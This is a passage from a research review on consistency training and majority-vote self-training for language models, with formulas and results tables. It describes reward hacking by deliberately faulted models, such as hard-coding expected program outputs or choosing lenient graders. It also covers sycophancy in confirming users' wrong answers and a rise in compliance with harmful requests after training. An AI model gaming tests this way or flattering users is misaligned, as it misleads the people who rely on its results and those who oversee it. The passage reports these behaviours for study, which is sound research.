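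### When the added text should change the answer

Whether a model should ignore a user's suggestion depends on how reliable the suggestion is. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the user suggests the second. If users are right with probability r and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other three options, Bayes' rule multiplies the second probability by r and the others by (1 − r)/3, then rescales all four to add up to 100%. The probabilities stay the same if r = 0.25, but the second option rises from 30% to 84% if r = 0.8.

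Giving the same answer with and without the suggestion is therefore ideal only if the user's suggestions are no more accurate than chance. Chua and colleagues chose the suggested option at random, so the suggestions in their training data carried no information about the correct answer, but a real user's suggestion may be much more informative.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether trained models can still benefit from correct suggestions. They compared BCT, ACT, attention consistency training and a reinforcement-learning method called rate matching. Rate matching gives each response to the prompt with the cue a reward of

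−(p − p₀)(y − p)

where p is the share of responses that give the suggested answer when the cue is present, p₀ is the share without the cue, and y is 1 if this response gives it and 0 if not. If the shares are 60% and 20%, a response with the suggested answer gets −0.16 and any other gets +0.24. The method therefore matches how often the answer appears, without copying a particular response.

All four methods made the models less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but reduced how often they followed correct ones by about as much. The researchers looked at questions that the models answered wrongly on their own, with the suggestion placed before the options. Before training, the models followed both correct and wrong suggestions more than half the time. The drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

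The protection also depended on where the suggestion appeared. In training, it always came before the question. When the researchers moved it to the end of the prompt, ACT and attention consistency training removed less than a tenth of the harmful effect. On Llama, the protection from rate matching depended much less on position. Training BCT with suggestions in four different places extended its protection to suggestions at the end of the prompt, but on Llama this halved its protection against suggestions at the front.

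The trained models still seem to process suggestions the same way, only more weakly. Gupta and colleagues identified a few attention units that carry a suggestion to the answer. Resetting those units to their values on the plain prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that suggestions still caused after training, compared with at most 12% for random units in the same layers.

They then tried to make BCT selective by using the correct answers to keep correct targets, replace wrong targets when the suggestion was right, and drop the remaining questions. On Gemma, correct suggestions still lost slightly more influence than wrong ones, and the training protected less against wrong suggestions. A bare "I think it's B" looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so a model can be selective only by using what it knows about the question. This may be especially hard for small models that answer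 with a single letter, like the two in this study.

Gupta and colleagues cite a more promising result from reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers instead of unchanged ones. The suggestions used in training were right half the time, and the models continued to perform well when the suggestion was right. But this method requires known correct answers, and consistency training was designed to work without them.

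## Effects on sycophancy, reward hacking and confidence

Training a model to agree with itself can make it side with users more often, cheat less on its tasks, or become more confident in its mistakes. An accuracy score doesn't measure these changes. Africa and Mani did the broadest study of them, listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*. They gave models a known fault, trained them for consistency, and compared how often the fault appeared before and after.

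### Four faults induced on purpose

Researchers use the term model organism, borrowed from biology, for a model with a fault they have induced in order to study it. Africa and Mani induced each of four faults in five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, using five random seeds, and once in each of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. That makes 108 organisms. The faults were:

- Reward hacking: getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The test had 24 tasks, on which a model could, for example, hard-code the expected outputs of a program or pick the most lenient grader.
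- Emergent misalignment: broad misbehaviour that appears after training on narrow bad examples, in this case 3,000 pieces of risky financial advice. The test had 56 open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.
- Spurious correlation: relying on a shortcut that happens to work in the training data. In the restaurant reviews used for training, the word "ambiance" went with a positive rating, and the test reviews broke this pattern.
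- Sycophancy: here, confirming a user's wrong answer. In about 20 training examples, a user gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. In the test, the user's answer was wrong.

At this stage, the average fault rate was 76.1% for reward hacking, 18.0% for emergent misalignment, 40.3% for spurious correlation and 77.6% for sycophancy.

Each organism then responded to new prompts (500 in the study's worked example), and a consistency method turned the responses into pseudo-labels. Africa and Mani fine-tuned the organism on these and repeated the test. Five of the seven methods work this way:

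- Self-confidence samples three responses and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
- Diverse decoding generates three responses by different procedures, and a separate ranking model picks the best.
- Multi-view consistency keeps a plain answer only if it matches the answer in at least one of two other formats.
- Self-refinement uses the model's revision of its own draft.
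- Self-rewarding has the model score its response from 0 to 5 and puts the score in front of the text.

The other two, BCT and ACT, train the model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it does to the same prompt without the cue.

### Results by fault and method

The table covers the models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Each cell gives the share of runs in which the fault became less frequent, then the average change in percentage points. Cells for the first five methods also give the standard deviation.

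| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | 44% (−2.8 ± 13.0) | 45% (0.0 ± 2.3) | 28% (+2.2 ± 7.8) | 12% (+4.2 ± 12.0) |
| Diverse decoding | 80% (−27.7 ± 28.6) | 38% (+0.2 ± 1.6) | 61% (−3.9 ± 12.1) | 42% (−1.7 ± 15.4) |
| Multi-view consistency | 44% (−2.0 ± 15.6) | 74% (−1.4 ± 1.7) | 36% (+2.5 ± 9.0) | 20% (+4.2 ± 14.7) |
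| Self-refinement | 80% (−11.6 ± 13.0) | 76% (−5.3 ± 5.9) | 48% (+0.1 ± 11.7) | 24% (+7.8 ± 16.8) |
| Self-rewarding | 40% (−1.5 ± 12.5) | 68% (−1.9 ± 3.3) | 60% (−2.7 ± 10.5) | 24% (+6.0 ± 13.9) |
| ACT | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−17.2) | 30% (+9.5) | 10% (+18.8) |
| BCT | 95% (−48.5) | 95% (−17.5) | 70% (−13.2) | 35% (+10.0) |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually declined, but sycophancy usually didn't. Diverse decoding and self-refinement reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs, while the other three pseudo-label methods did so in fewer than half. Most of the standard deviations are larger than the average changes, so a single run could easily show the opposite change.

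ACT and BCT had the largest effects, but possibly because they damaged the models, since a model that can no longer do a task can't cheat on it skilfully either. After ACT and BCT training, the models averaged 28.2% and 25.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, compared with about 52% for the pseudo-label methods. The size of the damage is uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by base model gives much lower MMLU scores for the same pseudo-label runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost at most 2.5 points when Irpan and colleagues trained it with ACT and BCT, so the damage may come from Africa and Mani's implementation.

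The runs counted as failing to reduce sycophancy include some that left it unchanged. The average increase was 4.2 points across the five pseudo-label methods, but it seems to come almost entirely from one model, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which rose by 19.8 points. That rise alone would produce an average of 4.0 across five models, so the other four had almost no net change. Some of those four may have started too close to 100% to rise much. The instruction-tuned version of the same Llama changed by −0.2 points, and Africa and Mani conclude that training on human feedback gives strong protection.

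Chua and colleagues and Irpan and colleagues had used BCT and ACT to reduce sycophancy, not increase it. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to their model organisms already being sycophantic, so that the responses to plain prompts were often sycophantic too. This explanation fits their own example poorly, because its plain prompt only asks for a greatest common divisor and doesn't include a user's answer for the model to agree with.

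Results also varied with model size. In the 70-billion-parameter models, the pseudo-label methods did not reduce reward hacking in any of ten runs, and it rose by 23.0 points on average. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by 22.2 points on average. These results are exploratory because each combination of model, fault and method was run only once, but they are a reason not to assume that the decline in reward hacking extends to larger models.

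### Selecting the highest-scoring output

Africa and Mani also proved conditions under which choosing among outputs makes a fault more or less common. Suppose a method samples k independent responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If higher-scoring responses are at least as likely to show the fault as lower-scoring ones, the selected response shows the fault at least as often as a random one, and its fault rate never falls as k grows. If higher-scoring responses are at most as likely to show the fault, the selected response shows it at most as often as a random one, and its fault rate never rises as k grows.

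The proof compares the highest of k scores with a single score S. The highest is at or below a level t only if all k are, which has probability P(S ≤ t)ᵏ. This is never more than P(S ≤ t), so selection shifts the scores upward. The fault rate of the selected responses is the average of η over these higher scores, so it rises if η increases with the score and falls if η decreases.

For example, suppose half of a model's responses get a high score and half a low one, and the fault appears in 60% of the high-scoring responses and 40% of the low-scoring ones. A random response shows the fault 50% of the time. With three samples, all three score low one time in eight, so the selected response shows the fault 7/8 × 60% + 1/8 × 40% = 57.5% of the time. More samples bring this rate closer to 60%, the highest value of η, which it can't exceed.

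In most of the study's measurements, η varied by less than ten points. For reward hacking in the larger instruction-tuned Llama, it ranged from 47% to 56%. Selection alone could therefore change the fault rate of the pseudo-labels by only a few points, much less than some of the changes after training.

### Training on the model's own text

If selection isn't the main cause, most of the effect should remain without it. Africa and Mani first varied the number of candidates for three methods on Llama 3.1 8B. With only one response, and therefore no selection, reward hacking fell by between 14.6% and 22.0%. With 16 candidates, it fell by between 7.3% and 9.8%.

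These appear to be relative changes in a small count, because the starting rate in this experiment was 22.78%, or 41 out of 180, and nearly all the changes are whole multiples of 1/41. If so, the best and worst of these results differ by only six responses, which could easily be chance. The experiment suggests that selection isn't needed for a reduction, but it can't show that more candidates make the result worse.

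A better test is greedy self-training, in which the model writes one response to each prompt by greedy decoding and trains on all the responses. Africa and Mani also tried selection by an external reward model. They ran each method 20 times per fault on four of the five smaller models.

| Fault | Five pseudo-label methods | Greedy self-training | External reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 58% (−9.1) | 70% (−7.1) | 65% (−6.2) |
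| Emergent misalignment | 61% (−1.8) | 80% (−0.8) | 75% (−0.5) |
| Spurious correlation | 46% (−0.3) | 40% (+1.2) | 40% (+1.7) |
| Sycophancy | 24% (+4.2) | 30% (−0.7) | 10% (+1.5) |

Greedy self-training, which involves no scoring or filtering, reduced reward hacking nearly as much as the five methods did on average. Diverse decoding was the only pseudo-label method that reduced it much more than greedy self-training did. Africa and Mani therefore attribute most of the effect to how the pseudo-labels as a whole differ from the model's usual output, rather than to the choice among candidates.

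The source of the text also mattered. Replacing half of the pseudo-labels with responses from a separate 8-billion-parameter Llama increased the reduction in reward hacking from 19.5% to 39.0%. With responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the reduction fell from 24.9% to 2.4%. The two starting figures should be equal, since neither involves replaced labels, so the gap between them shows roughly how noisy the results are.

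The changes in sycophancy are harder to explain. It stayed about the same under greedy self-training and rose under most of the other methods. Africa and Mani attribute the increases to scoring and selection, but self-refinement had the largest increase of the five methods even though it doesn't choose among candidates. Diverse decoding does choose among them, and sycophancy fell slightly. Only multi-view consistency differed significantly from greedy self-training, and it filters examples instead of picking the one with the highest score.

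Their broader explanation is that consistency training strengthens stable behaviour and weakens erratic behaviour. Sycophantic responses followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while reward hacks took many forms. When the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models labelled the same prompts, their outputs differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models rather than repeated responses from one. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly found that majority-vote training on contaminated questions can strengthen whichever tendency, safe or harmful, already dominates.

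### What induced faults can show

A fault induced by brief fine-tuning may be easier to remove than one that develops during a model's full training. Further fine-tuning on almost any text could gradually remove the induced fault, which would explain why greedy self-training worked so well. Africa and Mani leave open how well their model organisms represent deployed models. They also didn't test deliberate deception, which they expect to be a stable fault like sycophancy.

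The measurements also have weaknesses. Language models judged many of the responses, and the sycophancy judge had to label each response "agreed" or "corrected", with no option for one that made no sense.

A decline in one fault also doesn't mean that the model is safer in general. On StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, the organisms averaged 0.003 before consistency training and 0.113 afterwards, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. A passage in the paper's appendix describes this rise as an improvement, but lower scores are safer on this test. Africa and Mani recommend testing for safety both before and after consistency training, on models of the size developers intend to deploy.

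### Agreement grows faster than accuracy

Majority voting rewards agreement directly, so agreement can keep rising when accuracy doesn't. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the AIME 2024 questions, once with majority votes and once with correct answers. Under majority voting, the winning answer's share of the votes rose much faster and soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125. Majority voting raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, while training with the correct answers raised it to 62.7%.

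This is a problem for anyone who uses agreement to decide which answers to trust. Researchers often measure calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy, with the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

If a model always agrees with itself but answers only 22% of questions correctly, treating vote share as confidence gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.78. In the run by Wang and colleagues where agreement approached 100% as accuracy fell to zero, the ECE would have approached its maximum of 1.

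A model can also state its confidence in words. In *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this on unlabelled questions. Each response received the majority-vote reward for its answer, plus a reward of −(c − target)² for its stated confidence c. In one version, the target was 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other; in the second, it was the answer's share of the votes. If five of eight responses to the egg question end on $26, the first version trains the model to state 100% confidence in $26, and the second trains it to state 62.5%.

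The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024 and on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

| Confidence target | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | Natural Questions accuracy | Natural Questions ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.4% | 0.739 | 8.6% | 0.859 |
| Majority answer, 1 or 0 | 26.7% | 0.595 | 10.9% | 0.836 |
| Vote share | 28.3% | 0.065 | 10.6% | 0.155 |

Accuracy was similar in the two versions, but treating the vote as certain left the model nearly as overconfident as before. Using vote shares worked much better, partly because the shares came almost entirely from the model before training. Zhang and colleagues stored the original shares and moved them only 1% of the way toward the new ones after each pass through the data. If they had used the current shares, the confidence targets would have risen as the model's answers agreed more.

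They also prove that this calibration objective differs from the ideal one by at most 2ε, where ε is the average gap between an answer's vote share and its chance of being right. The guarantee is weak when most samples agree on a wrong answer, because ε is then large.

Training can make a model more overconfident with or without labels. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with correct answers and found that the paper's measure of overconfidence on AIME 2024 rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though accuracy improved.

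### Where the extra confidence comes from

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) studied a simpler loop with no vote or reward. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 trivia questions, then trained on its own answers for two passes. Its accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%.

The model's average confidence was already 96.3% at the start, which left little room to measure a rise, so the researchers first rescaled its probabilities to make confidence match accuracy. After five rounds, with the same rescaling, confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. On the 20% of questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

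Training a model on its own text doesn't have to make it more confident. If the samples y come exactly from the model's distribution p, the average gradient is

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The updates then cancel on average.

The loop broke this condition in two ways. It trained the model on each answer twice, which pulled the model toward that answer. It also left out the least likely tokens when sampling, so any token with a probability of at least 95% was certain to be chosen. The share of such tokens rose from 73% at the start to 90% after five rounds, as the model became more confident. The average token entropy of the model's answers fell by 60% over four rounds. Entropy stayed flat in a run with one pass per round and no tokens left out.

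The result helps interpret the greedy self-training in Africa and Mani's study. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which is the most extreme way to leave out unlikely ones, so training on its outputs should make a model more confident even without any selection among responses. Majority-vote training departs from the neutral case by design, since it reinforces only the responses that match the most common answer.

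### Fewer different answers

As probability moves to the model's most common answer, its answers become less varied. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, counted the different final answers in each training batch. Under majority voting, the number fell rapidly as accuracy collapsed, until the model gave the same answer across whole batches. *JURY-RL* (2026) attributes this loss of variety to GRPO, which penalizes responses that differ from the majority more heavily as the vote nears unanimity.

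Single-response accuracy can hide this loss. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 5% of the time. That answer will almost certainly appear among 256 samples, so the question counts toward pass@256. If training lowers the probability to 0.01%, the chance of getting the right answer in 256 samples drops to 2.5%. Single-response accuracy on that question falls by only five points, which a gain on an easier question can offset.

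Training with correct answers can also reduce pass@k. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) trained a model with correct answers using either GRPO or a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE. Both algorithms improved single-response accuracy on two sets of mathematics and science problems, but with many samples the trained models solved fewer problems than the original. On Minerva, one of those sets, the original model was right 24.4% of the time with one sample and solved 80.9% of the problems with 256 samples.

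Majority voting should remove more right answers than ground-truth rewards do, because it also penalizes right answers that lose the vote. Gupta and Joshi report a drop in pass@k for a model trained on its own wrong answers, which fits this. The loss from ordinary majority voting is probably smaller, because many of the labels are right.

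## Methods that keep errors from being reinforced

Majority-vote training does lasting damage when a wrong answer wins the vote and the update makes it more likely to win again. Researchers have tried to break this cycle by limiting updates when the vote is weak, taking the pseudo-label from a different source, protecting less common answers, or adding evidence from outside the model.

### Holding back on weak votes

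TTRL picks a pseudo-label for every question, even if only two of 64 responses agree. Yan and colleagues designed a stricter method, SCRL (Selective-Complementary Reinforcement Learning). It gives the leading answer a positive label only if that answer has at least 37.5% of the responses and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise, no answer gets a positive label.

SCRL also gives an answer a negative label if fewer than 12.5% of the responses give it and those responses have at least the average token entropy for the question. The entropy condition protects rare answers that the model reached with confidence. For Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2024, average entropy was 0.208 for correct responses and 0.288 for wrong ones. On MATH-500 the averages were closer, at 0.245 and 0.272.

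If p is an answer's share of the responses, the reward is p for a positive label, p − 0.125 for a negative label, and 0 for neither. A small extra term favours answers with low entropy. In the earlier group of 16, four responses end on 70, three on 35, two on 60, and seven on different numbers. No answer reaches 37.5%, so none gets a positive label. Leaving aside the extra term, if the seven answers that appear only once all have high entropy, each gets a negative label and a reward of −0.0625, while the other nine responses get 0. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of −1.13 and +0.88. If 35 is correct, its three responses get +0.88, compared with −0.58 under TTRL, but the four responses with the wrong answer 70 also get +0.88.

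The table shows single-response accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 responses per vote. TTRL's Minerva score is its peak before training deteriorated.

| Benchmark | TTRL | SCRL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 16.8% | 26.9% |
| AMC | 65.7% | 66.9% |
| MATH-500 | 85.7% | 85.6% |
| Minerva | 14.5% | 41.6% |
| GPQA | 25.5% | 25.4% |

Nearly all of SCRL's advantage comes from AIME 2025 and Minerva. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL scored 29.5% on Minerva, below TTRL's 31.6%. Yan and colleagues explain that this model's answers to physics problems are widely scattered, partly because it writes the same value in different forms or with different precision. Few answers then reach the threshold, so the model gets little positive reward.

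The negative labels seem to matter at least as much as the thresholds. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-3B reached 8.4% with the full method, 3.9% without the thresholds and 1.2% without negative labels. These differences are only one or two of the benchmark's 30 problems, but a larger experiment also supports this conclusion.

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) penalizes every response to a question when no answer gets at least three of the 16 votes. It sets all the rewards to zero and subtracts 1 from every advantage, which pushes the model away from all of its responses to the question. Skipping these questions instead gave about the same results as treating them like any others. Accuracy dropped sharply when the penalty was too strong or applied to questions with more agreement. Penalizing every response carries this risk because some of them may be right.

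For the other questions, RESTRAIN treats each distinct answer as the pseudo-label in turn and adds up the resulting losses, giving more weight to answers with more votes. A response ending on 35 is penalized when 70 is the label and rewarded when 35 is. The method also gives each question a weight based on how much the starting model's responses agreed. This weight is fixed, so growing agreement during training can't increase it.

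Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 DAPO problems. The table averages their scores on four mathematics tests and two science tests.

| Training | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 45.3% |
| TTRL | 40.0% | 46.5% |
| RESTRAIN | 46.1% | 60.6% |
| Correct answers | 49.0% | 56.2% |

Over all six tests, RESTRAIN averaged 51.0% and training on correct answers averaged 51.4%. The averages are this close because of the science tests; on mathematics, training on correct answers did better by about three points. Without the penalty, RESTRAIN's six-test average fell to 42.1%. When only the majority answer was used as the label, training collapsed and the average fell to 37.5%, slightly below the untrained model's 38.0%. Giving every answer equal weight made training collapse sooner.

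*Beyond Majority Voting* changes the vote with a method called SCOPE, which gives more weight to responses in which the model is more confident. SCOPE averages the model's confidence within each reasoning step and then across steps, so that one long step can't dominate. According to the summary in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026), SCOPE also divides the responses into subgroups and holds a separate vote for each one, using a random sample drawn from all the responses. When the vote is close, different subgroups can get different labels, so a correct runner-up sometimes earns a reward.

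*Beyond Majority Voting* reports relative improvements of 13.1% on AIME 2025 and 8.1% on AMC for its method, SCOPE. When Lin and colleagues tested SCOPE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it scored slightly below TTRL on both benchmarks. It helped their other two models on both, though the gain on one was small.

None of these methods reliably corrects a strong majority for a wrong answer. In the swapped egg example, five of eight responses end on $26 and two on the correct answer, $18. The wrong answer has 62.5% of the votes and leads by 37.5 percentage points, so it passes both of SCRL's thresholds. RESTRAIN gives it the most weight. Under SCOPE's weighted vote, the two correct responses would win only if their average confidence were more than 2.5 times that of the five wrong ones.

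### Labels from another wording or a slower model

In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) score each set of responses against a pseudo-label taken from a different source. In one version, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewords every training question. The majority answer to the reworded question becomes the label for the original, and vice versa.

Suppose the model leaves out the baking only when it reads the original egg question. Its majority answers are then $26 for the original and $18 for the reworded version. Swapping the labels rewards $18 on the original and $26 on the reworded version. This avoids reinforcing $26 on the original question, where it was the majority answer, but doesn't determine which answer is right. If the majority answer is $26 for both wordings, the swap changes nothing.

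In another version, the labels come from a vote over eight responses from a teacher model. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, as in Mean Teacher, but the fraction of the old average kept at each update rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. By a rough calculation, the starting model's weights would still make up about a fifth of the teacher's after 300 steps.

The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base after training on the same 14,000 DAPO problems.

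| Source of the label | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 64.1% | 73.4% | 40.8% |
| Vote on the other wording | 75.9% | 73.8% | 43.8% |
| Slowly updated teacher | 91.9% | 77.8% | 48.5% |
| Teacher's vote on the other wording | 90.5% | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| Correct answers | 85.1% | 83.6% | 52.9% |

Swapping labels between wordings kept training stable on MATH but not on DAPO. This makes sense if the model can learn a shortcut such as answering 1 to everything, because it would give that answer to both wordings, so the swapped labels would still match. A teacher that changes slowly discourages the shortcut, because a student that starts answering 1 gets no reward for it until the teacher's majority answers change too.

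Some of the benefit of rewording comes from having more varied questions. With Qwen3-8B-Base trained on MATH, ordinary majority voting on both sets of questions raised GSM8K accuracy from 89.8% to 93.5%, and swapping the labels raised it only to 93.7%. On MATH-500 and AMC, the swap accounted for most of the improvement, but the total gains were only 1.4 and 2.1 points.

Keeping the teacher fixed prevents it from picking up the student's shortcuts, but also prevents it from improving. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO with a fixed teacher, accuracy was 88.4% on GSM8K and 51.7% on AMC, compared with 94.0% and 54.4% with an updated teacher.

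This agrees with Wilson and colleagues' finding that labels from a frozen starting model produce less of the update that ground-truth labels would give than fresh labels do. The frozen labels also added slightly more misdirection (0.29 compared with 0.24). But these measurements cover a single step, and fresh labels can still lead to collapse over hundreds of steps. In Yu and colleagues' DAPO experiments, labels fixed at the start gave a six-test average of 43.1%, slightly above TTRL's 42.2%. A slowly changing teacher is a compromise between labels that go stale and labels that the student can change too easily. The teacher still learns from the student, so an error that persists in the student eventually reaches the teacher.

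### Keeping less common answers alive

A correct answer can win a later vote only if the model still produces it. EVOL-RL, a 2025 method, keeps the majority vote as its main signal and adds a reward for novelty. Yu and colleagues say this reward is meant to increase exploration, so that the model keeps trying different responses. Novelty alone doesn't indicate correctness, so the method can preserve useful alternatives without identifying which ones are useful.

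Lin and colleagues instead intervene when their flip rate suggests that answers are competing. Their method, TTRL-Guard, makes three changes:

- It reduces a question's weight in the loss while the majority answer keeps changing.
- During the same period, it gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the responses.
- Once a contested question has settled on one answer with high agreement, it skips some of the updates on that question.

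The reduced weight has to apply to the loss. Multiplying all the rewards for a question by the same number would have no effect under GRPO, because dividing by the rewards' standard deviation would cancel that number.

For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, TTRL-Guard reduced the share of degraded problems from 60.2% to 28.0%. (The same paper elsewhere gives TTRL's share as 53.8%.) Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 57.3%. Even so, only about 3 problems counted as learned for every 100 that degraded.

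Both right and wrong answers can receive the small reward, and a correct answer that appears in less than a quarter of the responses gets none. Skipping updates can stop a wrong answer from gaining more probability, but it doesn't restore the right answer's probability. Lin and colleagues also warn that settings chosen for one dataset may work badly on another. They found the method most useful when the model's starting accuracy was moderate.

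### How much exploration prevents collapse

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong the push for variety has to be. They study a single question on which each answer has its own score and training follows the average update, without sampling noise. In their simplest case, a response earns the probability that another response agrees with it, while a second term of strength c pulls all n answers toward equal probability. There are three regimes:

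- Below c = 1/n, one answer almost always takes over.
- Above c = n / (4(n − 1)), all the answers end up equally likely.
- Between these values, either outcome can be stable, and the starting probabilities decide which one occurs.

With ten answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. Suppose the leading answer starts with a share M of less than one half, and the others are equally likely. In the middle regime, the pull prevents a takeover if

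c > n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M)

Preventing collapse requires c above 0.18 if the leader starts at 20%, and above 0.27 if it starts at 40%, so it is easier early in training. For TTRL's majority-vote reward with groups of 16 and no division by the standard deviation, the thresholds are 0.36 and 0.77, so a value of c that works for one reward may fail for another.

A pull toward equal probabilities also erases what the model knows about the question. Hwang and Hwang therefore study a bonus for rare answers as well. Each response gets an extra reward of

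−b × log(share of the group with the same answer)

where b sets the strength of the bonus and log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose all but one of the G responses in a group agree. The majority-vote reward is 1 for each of them and 0 for the odd response. Before multiplying by b, the bonus is log G for the odd response and log(G/(G − 1)) for each of the others, a difference of log(G − 1). The odd response comes out ahead if b × log(G − 1) is greater than 1, so the threshold is

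b = 1 / log(G − 1)

For a group of 16, this is about 0.37. With a weaker bonus, the leading answer keeps gaining probability, while a stronger one stops the gain before that probability reaches 100%.

This calculation assumes that the bonus is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If GRPO divides only the majority-vote reward, the bonus must be larger. In a nearly unanimous group of 16, the division widens the gap between the two majority-vote rewards from 1 to 4.1 but leaves the bonus unchanged. The table gives the thresholds for free-form answers.

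| Responses per group | Bonus before division | Bonus after division, answers still varied | Bonus after division, nearly collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.51 | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 1.53 |
| 32 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.67 |
| 64 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 1.95 |

When the answers are still varied, adding the bonus after the division raises the threshold by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7. With ten fixed answers, the factor is 2.8 to 3.2. These calculations assume that one answer is the most likely and the others are equally likely.

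The same analysis explains why some common settings only delay collapse. In this model, a higher sampling temperature changes how fast the probabilities move but not where they end up. In practice, He et al. likewise found that a higher temperature kept training stable for longer. A penalty for moving away from the starting model resists collapse, but the strength that TTRL uses appears far too low to prevent it.

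### What the bonus preserved

Hwang and Hwang tested the thresholds by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems. They used the correct answers to choose problems so that the most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. With groups of eight, the predicted threshold was 0.51, and they used a bonus of 0.6.

A problem that was not already close to unanimous counted as collapsed when at least 95% of its readable answers were the same. After 200 steps without a bonus, 66% to 79% of these problems had collapsed. Adding the bonus before the division reduced this to between 0% and 2%, while adding it after the division left it at 62% to 77%. Tests of other bonus strengths put one threshold between 0.45 and 0.6 and the other between 1.2 and 1.8, as predicted.

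Pass@32 was 71.0% with the bonus before the division and 56.1% with plain TTRL, so the bonus kept many more problems solvable within 32 attempts. But pass@1 rose only from 35.4% in the untrained model to 36.5% with the bonus, compared with 48.1% without it, so the bonus prevented most of the improvement in single responses.

Having more correct answers among the samples helps only if there is a way to pick them out. When a separate reward model chose the best of 32 responses, accuracy was 52.6% after training without the bonus, 56.9% after training with it, and 60.3% with no training. On this deliberately difficult set, the bonus reduced the damage from training, but training still wasn't worthwhile for someone who planned to use that selector.

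### Why equal treatment can't correct the majority

Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration can't overturn a wrong majority if it treats all answers alike, meaning that swapping the labels of any two answers, such as $18 and $26, would only swap their updates.

If $26 starts ahead of $18, $18 can never catch up. To overtake $26, $18 would first have to become equally probable. The two answers would then receive identical updates and stay equal. Because the training path is unique both forward and backward in time, they would also have to have been equal from the start, which contradicts $26 starting ahead.

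A bonus for rare answers can stop $26 from taking all the probability and keep $18 among the samples. It can't make $18 the most likely answer, because the bonus depends only on how often an answer appears.

The proof covers average updates on a single question. In real training, a lucky vote can still change the leading answer early on, and updates from other questions can favour one answer. In one of Hwang and Hwang's experiments with shared parameters, some questions switched their leading answer even after collapsing. Neither luck nor the influence of other questions reliably favours the correct answer, so reliable correction needs a signal that depends on whether an answer is right.

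### Weighting votes with code

Liao and colleagues check responses by running code. A second language model turns each response's reasoning into a short Python program. If the program's result matches the response's answer, that response counts as five votes instead of one. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label, as in TTRL.

In the swapped egg example, suppose only the two $18 responses pass the check. They get ten votes, and the five $26 responses get five, so the correct answer wins. If two of the $26 responses also pass, $26 gets 13 votes and wins. This could easily happen, because a program that copies the response's reasoning may also leave out the baking. Checking with code works better for arithmetic mistakes than for misunderstandings of the question.

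The checks correctly classified 73% of responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but only 39% of the responses that passed were correct. These figures imply that about 21% of all the responses were correct, so passing the check roughly doubled the chance that a response was right. This explains why extra votes worked better than discarding every response that failed.

Code checks raised this model's post-training accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.8% to 20.8%. The gains were smaller on AMC (48.9% to 50.9%) and MATH-500 (73.0% to 74.6%). Using the second model as a judge without running code gave 18.3% on AIME. The weighting changed the majority answer on only 5.4% of AIME questions, far less than the share with false majorities. Extra votes also can't help when no response contains the correct answer.

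### Proof checkers and true labels

A more exact checker can make a bigger difference. Liao and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on puzzles about two characters, each either a knight who always tells the truth or a knave who always lies. A language model translated the Qwen model's solutions into logical constraints, and the Z3 solver checked them. This method raised accuracy from 52.1% to 78.5%, while ordinary TTRL lowered it to 48.6%.

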